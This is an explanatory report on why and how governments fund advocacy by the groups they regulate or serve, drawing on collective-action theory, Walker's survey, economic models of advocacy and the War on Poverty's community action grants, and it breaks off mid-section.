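# Government funding of advocacy by the groups that governments regulate or serve

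## What counts as government funding of advocacy

A government funds advocacy when its money sustains an organization that tries to influence public policy, often that government's own. The National Council of Senior Citizens, for example, pressed the U.S. Congress to protect and extend public benefits for older people. It got 96 percent of its revenue from the federal government, according to the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market think tank that opposes such payments. The United States and the European Union both fund advocacy, and the groups they have paid speak for poor people, older people, farmers, patients or the environment.

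An organization's total revenue does not show how much it spent on lobbying Congress. An organization can use public money to run a service and pay its lobbyists from members' dues, so "government funding of advocacy" needs a careful definition.

A patron is an outside funder of an organization whose members or beneficiaries do not fully pay for it. Patrons include rich individuals, foundations and companies, but this report is about government bodies that act as patrons. Advocacy is any organized attempt to influence public policy, including research, public campaigns, litigation and lobbying. *Understanding Advocacy* (Casey 2020) also includes attempts to influence the decisions of other institutional elites, and *Advocacy Organizations* (MacIndoe 2010) includes efforts at any kind of social change, such as marches. Lobbying is advocacy addressed directly to legislators or officials about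 a particular decision.

American law defines lobbying narrowly. The tax authority's definition covers attempts to influence legislation, so a charity that argues about a rule with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency has not lobbied, as the University of Oregon textbook *Social Movements and Advocacy* points out. Federal grant rules build on the tax definition. In the text that LegalFix reproduces, a recipient may not charge lobbying to its grant, but lobbying does not include nonpartisan research, discussion of broad social problems or technical advice that a legislator has requested. For contacts with executive officials, the version on CustomsMobile disallows only the cost of "improper" influence, meaning attempts to sway an award or a regulatory matter on grounds other than merit. A federal grant can therefore lawfully pay for a good deal of advocacy if the work fits the grant's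 purpose.

Organized representation means that a standing organization speaks to government for a group of people, as distinct from voting or individual complaint. Political scientists usually call such an organization an "interest group". Andrews and Edwards (2011), following earlier writers, define an interest group as a voluntary association independent of the political system that attempts to influence the government. A group that depends on government money does not clearly fit this definition, because its critics doubt that it is independent.

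Government funding of a nonprofit does not by itself count as government funding of advocacy. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a donor association concerned about dependence on the state, estimates that government supplied nearly a third of American nonprofit revenue in 2021–2023. But Independent Sector's *The Pursuit of Influence* (2024) reports a survey finding that only 31 percent of nonprofits have engaged in advocacy or lobbying. Counting all grants to nonprofits as subsidies for advocacy would therefore greatly overstate the amount.

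### Why members often do not pay

A group with a real constituency may still need a patron because of what economists call the free-rider problem, or the collective action problem. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a large group often will not organize to pursue a common interest, even when every member would gain, because each member gets the benefit whether or not he has paid for it. Until the 1960s, many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organize to pursue it.

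Import limits and price supports keep sugar expensive in the United States. GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, reviews studies that estimate the cost to consumers at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, or about $7 to $10 for each of some 335 million people.

Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign to repeal the program would cost $20 million, and that every dollar given to it raises its chance of success by one twenty-millionth. A shopper who stands to save $10 a year and gives $10 raises that chance by one in two million, so her expected return in the first year is about a two-thousandth of a cent. Consumers together would get back at least 125 times the cost of the campaign in that year, yet no single consumer has a financial reason to contribute. In general, if a person's own stake is *b* and the campaign costs *C*, a gift of *x* returns *bx/C*,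 so on these assumptions a self-interested person gives only if *b* is larger than *C*.

GAO counts about 14,000 sugar farms, which gain $100,000 to $190,000 a year each on average. That is far below the $20 million cost of a counter-campaign, so the average farm, like the shopper, has reason not to pay for one. Only 13 processors received marketing allocations in 2022, and at least 11 of them were either cooperatives or owned by families or companies that also own sugar farms. Divided among the 13, the producers' gain of at least $1.4 billion a year comes to over $100 million for each processor and the farms tied to it, so any one processor could sensibly pay for the whole counter-campaign.

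Sugar producers have an organization, the American Sugar Alliance, which rejects these estimates. It argues that GAO relied on old and discredited studies and that food companies would keep the savings from cheaper sugar. If the Alliance is right, shoppers have even less at stake and less reason to pay for an organization.

In a later dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) gives two conditions under which groups manage to organize. The first is small numbers, because a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members but only a millionth in a group of a million. The second is selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who have paid or penalties only for those who have not. A union can make membership a condition of employment. Farm organizations collect dues out of the rebates that cooperatives owe their members, which helps thousands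 of farms organize despite their numbers. Professional bodies offer certification, referrals and insurance. The unemployed have nothing comparable to offer or withhold, and Olson observes that there is no major country where most consumers, or most of the poor, belong to an organization that works mainly for them. He concludes that collective action tends overall to favor those who are already well placed.

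More people contribute to large causes than the theory, taken literally, predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three possible reasons: something has changed their incentives, they act from motives other than self-interest, or they misjudge their own interests. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, found the same problem in his data. Half of the citizen groups he surveyed, which were open to anyone regardless of occupation, were founded after 1960. Selective incentives could not explain them, since only about 15 percent offered their members insurance. He proposed instead that organizers had found money outside the membership. Hoefer (1999), in *Protection, Prizes or Patrons*, later tested this patronage explanation against two others on 127 human-service advocacy organizations in Washington. The results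 supported patronage and the older view that groups form to protect their members' interests, but not the view that people join for private rewards.

### The forms that support takes

Government can be a patron in at least seven ways, and they differ mostly in who decides how to spend the money.

| Form | What the government provides | Who controls the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founding a group | Start-up money, sometimes with an official's request that people organize | The agency decides whether to give; the organizers spend |
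| Operating grant | Money for general running costs | The group's own board, until renewal |
| Project grant | Money for one defined piece of work | The agency fixes the purpose; the group spends within it |
| Service contract | Payment for delivering a public service | The agency sets task and price; the group manages its staff |
| Legal duty to advocate | A statute that makes speaking for a population part of a funded body's job | The legislature sets the budget; the body spends it |
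| Reserved seats on a board | Votes for a group's representatives in a body that spends public money | The whole board; the representatives have only their votes |
| Compulsory levy | The legal power to collect from every firm in an industry | Usually a board drawn from the industry, under official supervision |

An association can cost very little to found. Walker describes federal officials who needed regular contact with the state and local administrators of a new program and urged them to form an association. The members could charge their travel to their own agencies, so the association hardly needed a budget.

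Operating grants leave a group the most freedom, and the European Union's grants to civil-society organizations in Brussels are the best-known current case. The group keeps that freedom only while its patron is content, and its members may not know who the patron is. The Central Intelligence Agency secretly funded the American National Student Association for years, and the association almost collapsed when the payments came to light in 1967. Project grants give the funding agency more control because it chooses the question the group works on. A project can still plainly be advocacy. Walker mentions regulatory agencies that funded groups that wanted to testify at their hearings.

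Service contracts are the hardest form to classify. According to *Nonprofit Organizations, Government and the Welfare State*, nonprofits received virtually none of federal social service spending in 1960 but later received more than half. A contract to run a shelter pays for beds and meals, but it also helps to pay for a director, an accountant and an office. A director who has run shelters for ten years is the person a legislative committee will want to hear from on homelessness. Even if the group charges none of her testimony to the contract, it may not be able to exist without that funding. *Restoring Integrity To Government*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quotes Heritage fellow Marshall Breger's complaint that advocacy subsidies are "often disguised through grants and contracts for legitimate public functions". Some may be, but most shelters would need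 a director even if no one in government wanted her opinion, so a contract alone is poor evidence that the government intended to fund advocacy.

When the law requires a group to advocate, the government's intention to support advocacy is explicit. The Older Americans Act places this duty on agencies that it funds to serve older people. Reserved seats on a board give a group a say over public money without necessarily giving it any. The local boards of the American War on Poverty, for example, had to include representatives of the poor. A compulsory levy comes closest to directly solving the free-rider problem that Olson described, because the government uses its power to tax on an industry's behalf and every firm has to pay.

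Many American states appoint a consumer advocate, a public official who argues for households when a utility company asks to raise its rates. The official may do the same work as a consumer group, and may do it better, but falls outside the subject of this report because a statute defines whom the official represents and the state hires the staff. A funded group chooses its own positions, through its members or its board, and can look for other income if the government dislikes those positions.

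### How common it was in Walker's survey

Walker's article remains the standard source for how often the American government has funded interest groups. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 national groups listed in a Washington directory and got 564 usable replies. The article gives the response rate as 64.8 percent, but 564 out of 913 is 61.8 percent. The survey covered voluntary associations with open membership and an interest in national policy. It excluded trade unions, corporations, public interest law firms, research centers, nonprofits without members, and groups that worked only in a state or city.

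He sorted the groups by where their members worked. Profit-sector groups are mainly trade associations. Nonprofit-sector groups, such as the National Association of Counties, consist of public and charitable bodies or the professionals who work in them. Mixed groups draw members from both sectors, and citizen groups have no occupational requirement for membership.

| Type of group | Received government money at founding, founded 1840–1945 | Received government money at founding, founded 1946–1980 | Average share of 1980 revenue from government |
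| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit sector | 3.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Mixed | 6.3% | 12.5% | 9.3% |
| Nonprofit sector | 10.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% |
| Citizen | 8.6% | 10.1% | 8.9% |

The increase in the nonprofit sector, from about one group in ten to almost one in three, is the only change over time based on a reasonable number of groups. The doubling among mixed groups was from two of 32 to four of 32. The government's role at founding barely changed among citizen groups, the kind people usually have in mind when they argue about this subject. *Resources and Agendas* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2021), drawing on Walker's later book, describes citizen groups as disproportionately reliant on individual donors and foundations.

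Government was also cautious about funding new groups. Of the 210 groups that reported government support, 70 percent received it only for running costs, after they were established. Another 17 percent started with money from both government and other patrons, and 13 percent started with money from government alone. Agencies that helped start a group tended to keep funding it, though the correlation is moderate (0.37, where 1 would be perfect).

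Walker could survey only groups that still existed in 1980, so the founding figures overstate how common government money was if groups that started with it survived better than others, and understate it if they survived worse. The revenue column gives averages, so 8.9 percent for citizen groups could mean that many groups received a little government money or that a few depended on it. The column also misses some public money, because public agencies often paid their employees' dues and conference travel, which the groups recorded as ordinary income from members. Walker thought the hidden amount was probably substantial. It would be largest in the nonprofit sector, where the government's recorded share was highest and many of the members were public officials.

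## Why a government pays for pressure on itself

Officials pay people to argue with the government largely because a government consists of many offices with different goals. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, called it a puzzle that governments do not behave as one coherent body. In France, for example, the minister responsible for a state-owned company defends its technical ambitions while the finance minister tries to hold down the deficit. A pressure group that receives a grant from one office often makes trouble for another.

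The literature offers six main motives, and a single grant can serve several of them.

### A constituency for the agency

An agency's budget depends on legislators. Every department head asks them for more money, so one more request carries little weight compared with a letter from several hundred organized voters in their own district. Officials therefore gain allies when they help organize the people they serve. These allies can press for the agency's budget and defend the agency when someone proposes to close it.

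The American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farm lobby, grew out of a federal program. In 1911 the Chamber of Commerce of Binghamton, New York, opened a "farm bureau" as one of its divisions, with money from the U.S. Department of Agriculture and a railroad. Three years later Congress passed the Smith-Lever Act, which set up the Agricultural Extension Service to bring agricultural research to farmers. *The Farm Bureau* describes a system in which the federal government and the states split the cost equally, state agricultural colleges supervised the work, and counties took on agents to advise farmers. An agent could not visit every farm, so he needed an association of farmers who would come to meetings. According to EBSCO's *American Farm Bureau Federation (AFBF)*, the agents were the main force behind the new county bureaus and later promoted state associations. Farmers from 30 states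 founded the national federation in Chicago in 1919.

The department was open about the partnership. Alfred True, who administered the Smith-Lever Act until 1923, devoted about seventeen pages of the official history, *A History of Agricultural Extension Work in the United States* (1928), to the farm bureau federations. In the foreword, a colleague described extension as work in which "governments and people counseled together and financed and directed a common enterprise", and added that the arrangement had raised many problems about who was responsible for what.

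According to EBSCO, the agents' purpose was to raise yields, so the lobby may have been a by-product of their teaching. The department still gained from it. By the Depression the Farm Bureau was a major force in Washington, and Living History Farm's *Ag Lobbies Washington* claims that Franklin Roosevelt let the bureau write most of the Agricultural Adjustment Acts of 1933 and 1938. Even if that is an exaggeration, those laws put the department in charge of paying farmers to limit their crops, which gave it far more money and power than its advisory work had.

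The political scientist Grant McConnell saw this history as a loss. In *The Decline of Agrarian Democracy* (1953), he contrasted the Farm Bureau, which mainly served larger commercial farmers, with the Populists of the late nineteenth century, who had claimed to speak for all common people. One Department of Agriculture program had built up the Farm Bureau, which then helped to destroy another, the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to tenants and poor farmers. The Farm Bureau campaigned against the agency in the 1940s, and Congress abolished it in 1946.

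The federal government helped business form its national organization even more directly. By 1911 Charles Nagel, the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, had decided that Washington needed one central body in touch with chambers of commerce and trade associations across the country. *Charles Nagel and the United States Chamber of Commerce* (Jones, 1941) recounts that President Taft raised the idea in a message to Congress that December and, on March 1, 1912, formally asked Nagel to start the movement. The next day Nagel sent invitations to more than 2,000 business organizations. According to the Hagley Museum and Library, about 700 delegates came to Washington on April 22 and formed the Chamber of Commerce of the United States.

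Nagel told the delegates that earlier attempts had failed partly because the government "was never in a position to recognize one as against the other". The Taft administration supplied that recognition, which cost little beyond the letters and a conference. The department soon benefited from the Chamber's support. In 1915 the Chamber's annual meeting passed a resolution, reprinted in *The National Chamber of Commerce*, urging Congress to increase the Department of Commerce's appropriation so that it could collect industrial statistics. Nagel, by then out of office, sat on the Chamber's board.

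After Roosevelt's election, the Chamber became an active critic of the New Deal, according to the archival database SNAC, although it worked closely with his administration during the war. It was able to oppose the government because its members funded it.

An agency may also stop needing to pay for advocacy. *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005) analyzed more than 45,000 lobbying registrations from 1996 to 2000 and found that groups lobbied largely on issues where the government was already active. The government's attention to an issue explained the amount of lobbying more consistently than government spending or the number of firms did. The existence of an established program is therefore enough to attract defenders, at least among people who can afford a lobbyist. Officials have a lasting reason to pay only if the people they serve cannot organize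 without their help and the group keeps defending the agency. The official tie between the Extension Service and the Farm Bureau ended in the 1950s, long after the Farm Bureau could sustain itself.

### Evidence from both sides

Officials making a decision need the arguments for and against it, and someone has to find them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, showed that two partisans can do this work for less money than a neutral investigator.

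Suppose a ministry can raise, lower or keep the legal limit on a pesticide. Evidence of crop losses would favor raising it, and evidence of harm to health would favor lowering it. If the ministry receives only one kind of evidence, it changes the limit accordingly. If it receives both kinds or neither, it keeps the current limit.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model and sets out two more assumptions that the argument needs. The ministry cannot observe effort, because an honest search that finds nothing looks the same as no search. It also cannot write a contract that pays for good evidence, because a court could not verify what counts as good, although the ministry knows good evidence when it sees it. A contract can refer only to the decision. A bonus cannot be negative.

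In an example with invented numbers, searching one side of the question takes $6,000 worth of effort and has a 40 percent chance of turning up evidence, whatever happens on the other side.

The ministry could hire two advocates and promise one a bonus if the limit goes up and the other a bonus if it goes down. An advocate who searches wins if she finds evidence and her opponent does not. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. If she doesn't search, she never wins. A bonus of $25,000 is therefore worth $6,000 to her on average, which is just enough to cover her effort, so she searches. The ministry expects to pay the two advocates $12,000 in total, which equals the cost of their work.

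A neutral investigator has to search both sides himself. The ministry cannot reward him for leaving the limit alone, because he could earn that reward without searching, so it promises him a bonus for a change in either direction. If he searches only one side, he has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. If he searches both, he gets it when exactly one search succeeds, which has a 48 percent chance. The second search adds only 8 percentage points because it will sometimes turn up evidence that cancels what he found in the first. For that gain to be worth another $6,000 of effort, the bonus has to be $75,000.

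| Invented example | Two advocates | One neutral investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus | $25,000 to whichever advocate wins | $75,000 for a change either way |
| Chance that the ministry pays a bonus | 48% | 48% |
| Ministry's expected bill | $12,000 | $36,000 |

The ministry gets the same evidence and makes the same decisions in both columns, but it pays three times as much with a neutral investigator. If it offered him $25,000, he would search only one side. In general, when a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, an advocate needs a bonus of *K*/[*x*(1−*x*)] and a neutral investigator needs *K*/[*x*(1−2*x*)]. If *x* is one half or more, no bonus will make the neutral investigator search both sides.

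Dewatripont and Tirole had lawyers and government officials in mind. A ministry does not pay an environmental group a bonus for winning, and does not need to, because the group already wants the limit lowered. The grant pays for the group's search for evidence. The growers in the example can probably pay for their own research, so the theory gives the ministry a reason to fund the side that the collective action problem has left without money, but not a side that would have searched anyway.

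Beniers and colleagues consider how evidence that arrives in stages complicates this. Once the growers' advocate has found something, the other advocate can no longer get the limit lowered and can at best keep it where it is. If he earns nothing for that, he stops looking. If the ministry rewards him for it, he may collect without having worked, so the ministry overpays. They propose that the advocates take turns, as in many European budgets, where spending ministries first argue for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The ministry can then set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found, but the process takes longer or leaves each side less time to search. The incentive problem may be smaller for a real environmental group than for a hired advocate, since the group usually also cares about stopping a higher limit.

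A bigger difficulty is that advocates may hide or forge evidence, which nobody can do in the model that Beniers and colleagues use. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) let advisers withhold what they find, and conclude that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker works harder but reveals less. A ministry that pays for only one partisan therefore gets energetic research that leaves out whatever weakens the partisan's case, and it needs an opponent with enough money to find what is missing. The assumption that a contract can refer only to the decision matters less than it seems to, because *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that pay for information and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

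The officials who want to pay advocacy groups for evidence are those who are still undecided, such as a legislative committee or a regulator that otherwise hears only from industry. Once they decide, more evidence for the losing side is a nuisance to them. They also have no reason to pay if they can find and check the evidence cheaply themselves.

### Outsiders who complain

Legislators write laws but rarely see how agencies apply them. A legislature that oversees 1,000 local benefit offices and has enough staff to inspect 50 a year would see each office about once in twenty years. Claimants are in every office every day and soon notice when officials ignore the rules.

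McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called oversight by inspection "police patrols" and oversight by complaint "fire alarms". Under a fire-alarm system, Congress gives citizens and groups the means to catch an agency that breaks the law, such as access to information, a right to comment on draft rules and a right to sue, and steps in when somebody complains. Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight, but McCubbins and Schwartz replied that its members had sensibly preferred the more efficient method. They argued that patrols waste time on violations that bother nobody, while complaints come from voters who will be grateful for help and who do much of the work of finding the problem. They may have overstated their case, since Congress also does a great deal of oversight without a complaint.

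People can complain only if they know that an agency has broken a rule and whom to tell. Large companies employ lawyers who notice violations, but benefit claimants usually do not, so a legislature that relies on complaints will hear about the companies' problems but not the claimants'. A grant to an organization that represents claimants brings their problems to the legislature's attention for much less than the cost of inspecting every office.

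An advocacy group can be useful even if it knows less than the agency it pressures. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (2013) models an industry whose regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates. The activists in the model are less informed than the regulator and do some harm of their own, but they can still make society better off by disciplining the regulator. The model also assumes that money does not sway the activists. That assumption is hard to keep if the regulator pays them, so a legislature that wants honest complaints about an agency should not let the agency control the grant.

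Legislators want this kind of monitoring more than the agencies do. Their interest is likely to fade when their own party runs the agency, because complaints then embarrass the party. It may also fade if inspections become cheap enough to replace complaints.

### Legitimacy without votes

A body has legitimacy when people accept its right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. An elected legislature can justify that right by its members' election, but an appointed commission or an international organization has much less to justify it with, and its critics will ask who gave it the right to tell them what to do.

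An appointed regulator can answer its critics by saying that it listened to everyone affected, but somebody has to speak for those people. Companies will come to a hearing at their own expense. If nobody else comes, the hearing looks like a private meeting between the regulator and the industry. The regulator can better defend the hearing in public if it pays for consumer, patient or environmental groups to take part. The European Union, which has an elected parliament but gives an appointed Commission wide powers, is the main example later in this report.

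Supporters of "associative democracy" argue that voluntary associations should take on some of the work of governing. *Introduction: associative democracy, corporatism, and beyond* presents this delegation as a way, in principle, to make democracy deeper, more effective and more legitimate. In practice, a farmer who has never heard of the association that represents him has little reason to accept a decision just because the association attended the meeting. The presence of funded groups probably does more to persuade legislators, journalists and other organizations, who follow such meetings, than to persuade the general public.

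A patron with this motive has to tolerate criticism. Praise from a group that depends on the commission convinces nobody who knows where the money comes from, so a group that sometimes opposes the commission is more useful to it. The leaders may still prefer an obedient group if they expect no one to look at its accounts, but they risk exposure, as happened with the CIA's payments to the National Student Association.

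The leaders of a body feel the need for legitimacy more than its technical staff do. They have less reason to fund the groups if the body gains its own mandate, for example through direct elections, or if the public stops believing that the groups are independent.

### Co-optation

Some groups get public money because they could do damage without it. Funding them can be a form of co-optation, which means bringing critics into an official structure so that they support it or oppose it less. The classic account of co-optation is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) by the sociologist Philip Selznick.

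Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Private power companies fought it, and local leaders had reason to fear that a large federal agency would push them aside. TVA's directors announced that they would work through the region's existing institutions, which they called the "grass roots" approach. They paid the state agricultural colleges and their extension services to carry out the farm program. The extension services had earlier helped to build the Farm Bureau, so the federal government had helped to create the farm interests that TVA now had to win over.

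Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an agency gives people a visible place in its structure and a share of the responsibility but little power, mainly to look legitimate. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence, usually without announcing it, to people strong enough to threaten it. The Tennessee Valley Authority's farmer associations were closer to the formal kind, while the agricultural colleges got real influence.

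TVA's agricultural staff took the colleges' side in disputes with other New Deal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, and helped keep the federal Soil Conservation Service out of the valley. TVA also kept less of the land around its reservoirs in public ownership. In exchange, it got the support of influential southern farm leaders while its electricity program was under attack. Co-opting its critics changed TVA's own policy as well as their behavior.

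Selznick's account of the causes is open to argument. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of TVA's early history, explains that history through New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On that reading, TVA's direction depended on who won a series of fights, and outside threats are only part of the explanation. The exchange of influence for support still usefully describes what a patron may want.

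The leaders of a new or threatened agency are the most likely to want to fund groups that put pressure on it. They have no reason to pay a group too weak to hurt them, as poor people's organizations often are. They will stop paying when the danger has passed, when a group's leaders can no longer keep their members quiet, or when the policy changes the group demands become too expensive.

### Correcting unequal organization

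Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers thought the state should address the bias toward the well placed that Olson had described. In *Secondary Associations and Democratic Governance* (1992) they discussed "secondary associations," organizations such as unions, neighborhood associations and environmental groups that stand between individuals or firms and the state.

Cohen and Rogers start from the fact that organized groups influence policy. If some interests have strong organizations and others have none, policy will favor the organized ones even when every adult has a vote. They argue that this pattern isn't natural, because laws on union recognition, taxes and subsidies affect which groups form and survive. A government can therefore use the same tools to help interests that lack an organization. It can also give the stronger associations public work, such as helping to run training programs or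 enforce safety rules.

In a companion article, *Associations and Democracy* (1993), Cohen and Rogers applied this to American workers, whom they described as barely represented in the economy and only very imperfectly represented in the state. They wrote that the basic remedy for under-representation is to improve the conditions in which people organize, within the limits set by other democratic norms. They did not want the state to dictate how associations run themselves. Tirole used economics to reach a partly similar conclusion, that a well-functioning democracy needs advocates for underrepresented groups because industries can capture officials. His example was consumer advocates inside government, whereas Cohen and Rogers wanted independent organizations.

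But the state then chooses which interests count. If it funds an organization for tenants, it must decide which of two rival tenants' unions to pay, and whether small landlords deserve one too. The governing party has an obvious incentive to choose groups whose members vote for it. The summary of *Associations and Democracy* (Cohen and Rogers 1995), the book that grew out of the debate, acknowledges that a larger public role could cost associations their autonomy and turn them into tools of social control. It could also strengthen groups that falsely claim to be the only voice of a population. Claus Offe, one of the critics who replied in the same volume, doubted that representative institutions are so easy to reshape, and Andrew Szasz proposed social movements as an alternative.

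Cohen and Rogers can answer that the state already affects which interests get organized, so refusing to fund anyone preserves advantages that past policy helped to create. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the present pattern is neutral, but it does not show that officials would choose well. The Farm Bureau is a discouraging precedent, because public officials set out to bring farmers together and the larger commercial farmers ended up with most of the influence. Deciding that an interest deserves a voice does not determine which of the people who share it will speak for it. A fixed formula, or a rule that sends money to the groups that people join, would at least give officials fewer chances to favor their friends.

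Parties and legislators whose supporters are badly organized have the most reason to want such grants, partly on principle and partly to win votes. The grants are at risk when those politicians lose power. A grant also loses its justification if the group becomes able to fund itself.

### When the money stops

A group's first serious criticism of its patron helps to show why the patron was funding it. If an official wanted political support or a quiet critic, the funding has failed. But a legislator who wanted evidence or complaints may find the criticism useful, particularly if it is about somebody else's department.

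| Motive | Who in government wants it | What the patron gets | When payment lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constituency | Agency officials | Defenders of the agency's budget and powers | The agency's clients organize without help, or the group turns against the agency |
| Information | Undecided ministers, committees and regulators | Evidence that nobody else would look for | Officials have decided, or can find and check the evidence cheaply themselves |
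| Monitoring | Legislators | Early and cheap warning of an agency's failures | Complaints embarrass the legislators' own side, or inspection becomes cheaper |
| Legitimacy | Leaders of bodies with weak electoral backing | A public hearing for the people affected | The body gains its own mandate, or the public stops believing in the groups' independence |
| Co-optation | Leaders of threatened agencies | Less opposition | The threat passes, the group cannot restrain its members, or it demands too much |
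| Equal organization | Parties and legislators with badly organized supporters | Fairer representation, and perhaps votes | Those politicians lose power, or the group can pay for itself |

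## The War on Poverty and the participation of the poor

In 1964 the U.S. government began paying for local organizations that poor people would help to run. President Lyndon Johnson had declared a "War on Poverty", and that year's Economic Opportunity Act created the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) to lead it. Through its Community Action Program, OEO funded local community action agencies to run programs such as job training, preschools and neighborhood centers. The act required these programs to have the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served.

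Some recipients used the money to organize tenants, parents and people on welfare, who then made demands on mostly state and local officials. One level of government was therefore paying for pressure on another. Mayors were protesting within a year, and Congress rewrote the rules in 1966 and 1967.

### How the clause got into the act

At the end of Johnson's presidency, the Office of Economic Opportunity compiled an official history that draws on the recollections of the people who drafted the act. The history is frank about failures, but its details are more useful than its praise because the agency was writing about itself.

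Community action grew out of two earlier experiments. In 1959 the Ford Foundation began paying for coordinated social programs in poor city neighborhoods, which it called "gray areas". Except in Oakland, its city grants went to newly created corporations rather than to the city government. The corporation in New Haven, which became the model, had a nine-member board representing the mayor, the redevelopment agency, the school board, private charities, a citizens' group and Yale University. According to the history, the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) took over almost all of the foundation's ideas but added the participation of the poor.

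The other experiment was President Kennedy's Committee on Juvenile Delinquency, which his brother Robert chaired. It relied on a theory by the sociologists Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, who argued that young people in slums want the same things as everyone else and turn to crime when they find no legitimate way to get them. On this view, a city has to change its schools, employers and welfare agencies to reduce delinquency. The committee paid for planning in sixteen cities. Sanford Kravitz, who coordinated its program, concluded that some of the grants had failed outright, and that local agencies almost never let residents help plan the programs meant for them.

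In October 1963 Kennedy told his chief economic adviser, Walter Heller, to assemble antipoverty proposals, and Heller's staff collected 58 from federal departments. Johnson endorsed the effort the day after Kennedy's assassination. The proposals had no common theme until two officials from the delinquency committee, David Hackett and Richard Boone, suggested community action. William Cannon of the Budget Bureau, the office that prepares the president's budget, proposed trying it in ten areas. Within a week in December, community action went from a minor item to the entire planned program.

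Boone worried that organizations might arrange a local plan among themselves and leave out the poor. At a meeting on February 4, 1964, he repeated the phrase "maximum feasible participation" until Adam Yarmolinsky, a senior member of the drafting group, remarked that he had used it four or five times. Boone asked how often he would have to use it before it became part of the program. "Oh, a couple of times more," Yarmolinsky answered. Harold Horowitz, the government lawyer who drafted that part of the bill, had at first required only that each agency's board include people representative of neighborhood groups. His second draft, of February 24, contained Boone's phrase.

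The drafters had fairly modest aims. Kravitz recalled that they mostly discussed new jobs for poor people as program aides and seats for them on neighborhood advisory boards. Nobody asked whether residents should control a community action agency. Yet Horowitz remembered Kravitz calling the clause a twenty-five-year leap in the design of public programs, so at least one drafter knew it was unusual. The final wording also went beyond jobs and advice, because it applied to how a program was "developed, conducted, and administered".

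Congress hardly discussed the clause. When Representative Sam Gibbons of Florida reviewed the 1964 hearings two years later, he found that only one witness, Robert Kennedy, had mentioned the words, and only for a couple of lines. Gibbons told his colleagues that some people thought the words revolutionary, while others took them as a friendly way of saying that the programs should employ the poor. The act did not define "feasible", so OEO had to decide how much participation was enough.

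### How the money bypassed city hall

The Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) could fund any public agency or private nonprofit that was "broadly representative of the community". A group of residents, churches and charities could therefore set up a corporation and apply to Washington without the mayor's permission. If OEO approved the application, it paid the corporation directly, and the corporation could run the programs itself or pay other local organizations to run them. The community had to contribute only 10 percent of the cost, a share that Congress raised to 20 percent in 1966.

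State governments had little part in this. Governors could veto a project, but in September 1967 OEO counted only 28 vetoes in 21,000 grants. OEO also paid for small state offices to advise local agencies, which Congress had approved partly to placate the governors. Headquarters staff regarded these offices as an obstacle, and in a 1965 telephone survey their directors complained bitterly that OEO ignored them.

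Philadelphia was among the first cities to learn how the new system worked. Mayor James Tate appointed a 13-member task force, 11 of them city officials, and asked for $13 million. William Haddad, who ran OEO's inspections, recalled that the mayor was stunned to hear that city officials could fill no more than a third of the board. This was a month before the 1964 election, but Tate, a Democrat, appealed to his political contacts without success. The independent board that replaced his task force had 30 members: five mayoral appointees, one judge, twelve representatives of the poor, and twelve people from religious, racial and labor organizations and social agencies.

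Haddad's inspectors telephoned board members to check that they were really poor. Sargent Shriver, the director of OEO, relied so heavily on their reports that the inspectors had a virtual veto over the early grants. They clashed with the officials who ran the Community Action Program, who thought grant decisions were theirs to make. OEO could also cut off an agency it had already funded. It ended a program in Franklin County after spending $155,000, because the board had shut out the poorest part of the county and a 30-member advisory committee had no low-income members.

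OEO was much gentler with Chicago. In April 1964 Mayor Richard Daley told a House committee that the city would control the program as it controlled its existing ones. When a congressman objected that the bill would not do that, Daley replied, "As far as we are concerned, Congressman, that is what it does." The next month Yarmolinsky assured Daley's representative that federal officials would deal only with the mayor's committee and would go around a city only if it had no coordinated effort. In 1965 The Woodlawn Organization, a Black neighborhood group in Chicago, protested that "rich whites and their carefully chosen black flunkies" were making decisions for the poor. OEO later funded the group directly. OEO could bypass a mayor, but it did so selectively, and a powerful mayor could keep most of the money under his control.

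### Three grants that paid for organizing

In early 1965 OEO gave Syracuse University a little over $300,000 to train community organizers. Its consultant was Saul Alinsky, a Chicago organizer who taught poor neighborhoods to win concessions by confronting landlords and officials. As part of their training, the organizers helped Syracuse public-housing tenants form associations and protest against the housing authority. They also registered voters in poor neighborhoods before the mayoral election that November. The Republican mayor, William Walsh, saw this as a federally funded campaign against him, but he won the election. By the end of the year OEO had stopped funding the project directly and told the organizers to apply through the city's official community action agency, with which they had been in conflict.

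The Child Development Group of Mississippi ran preschools under Head Start, OEO's program for poor children. It received about $1.5 million for the summer of 1965 and enrolled about 6,000 children. Many of its founders came from the civil rights movement, and it hired poor Black parents as teachers, aides and cooks. In much of Mississippi, a Black worker who tried to register to vote could lose her job. Local employers could not take away a federally funded job, so the preschools protected political activity even when they did not organize any.

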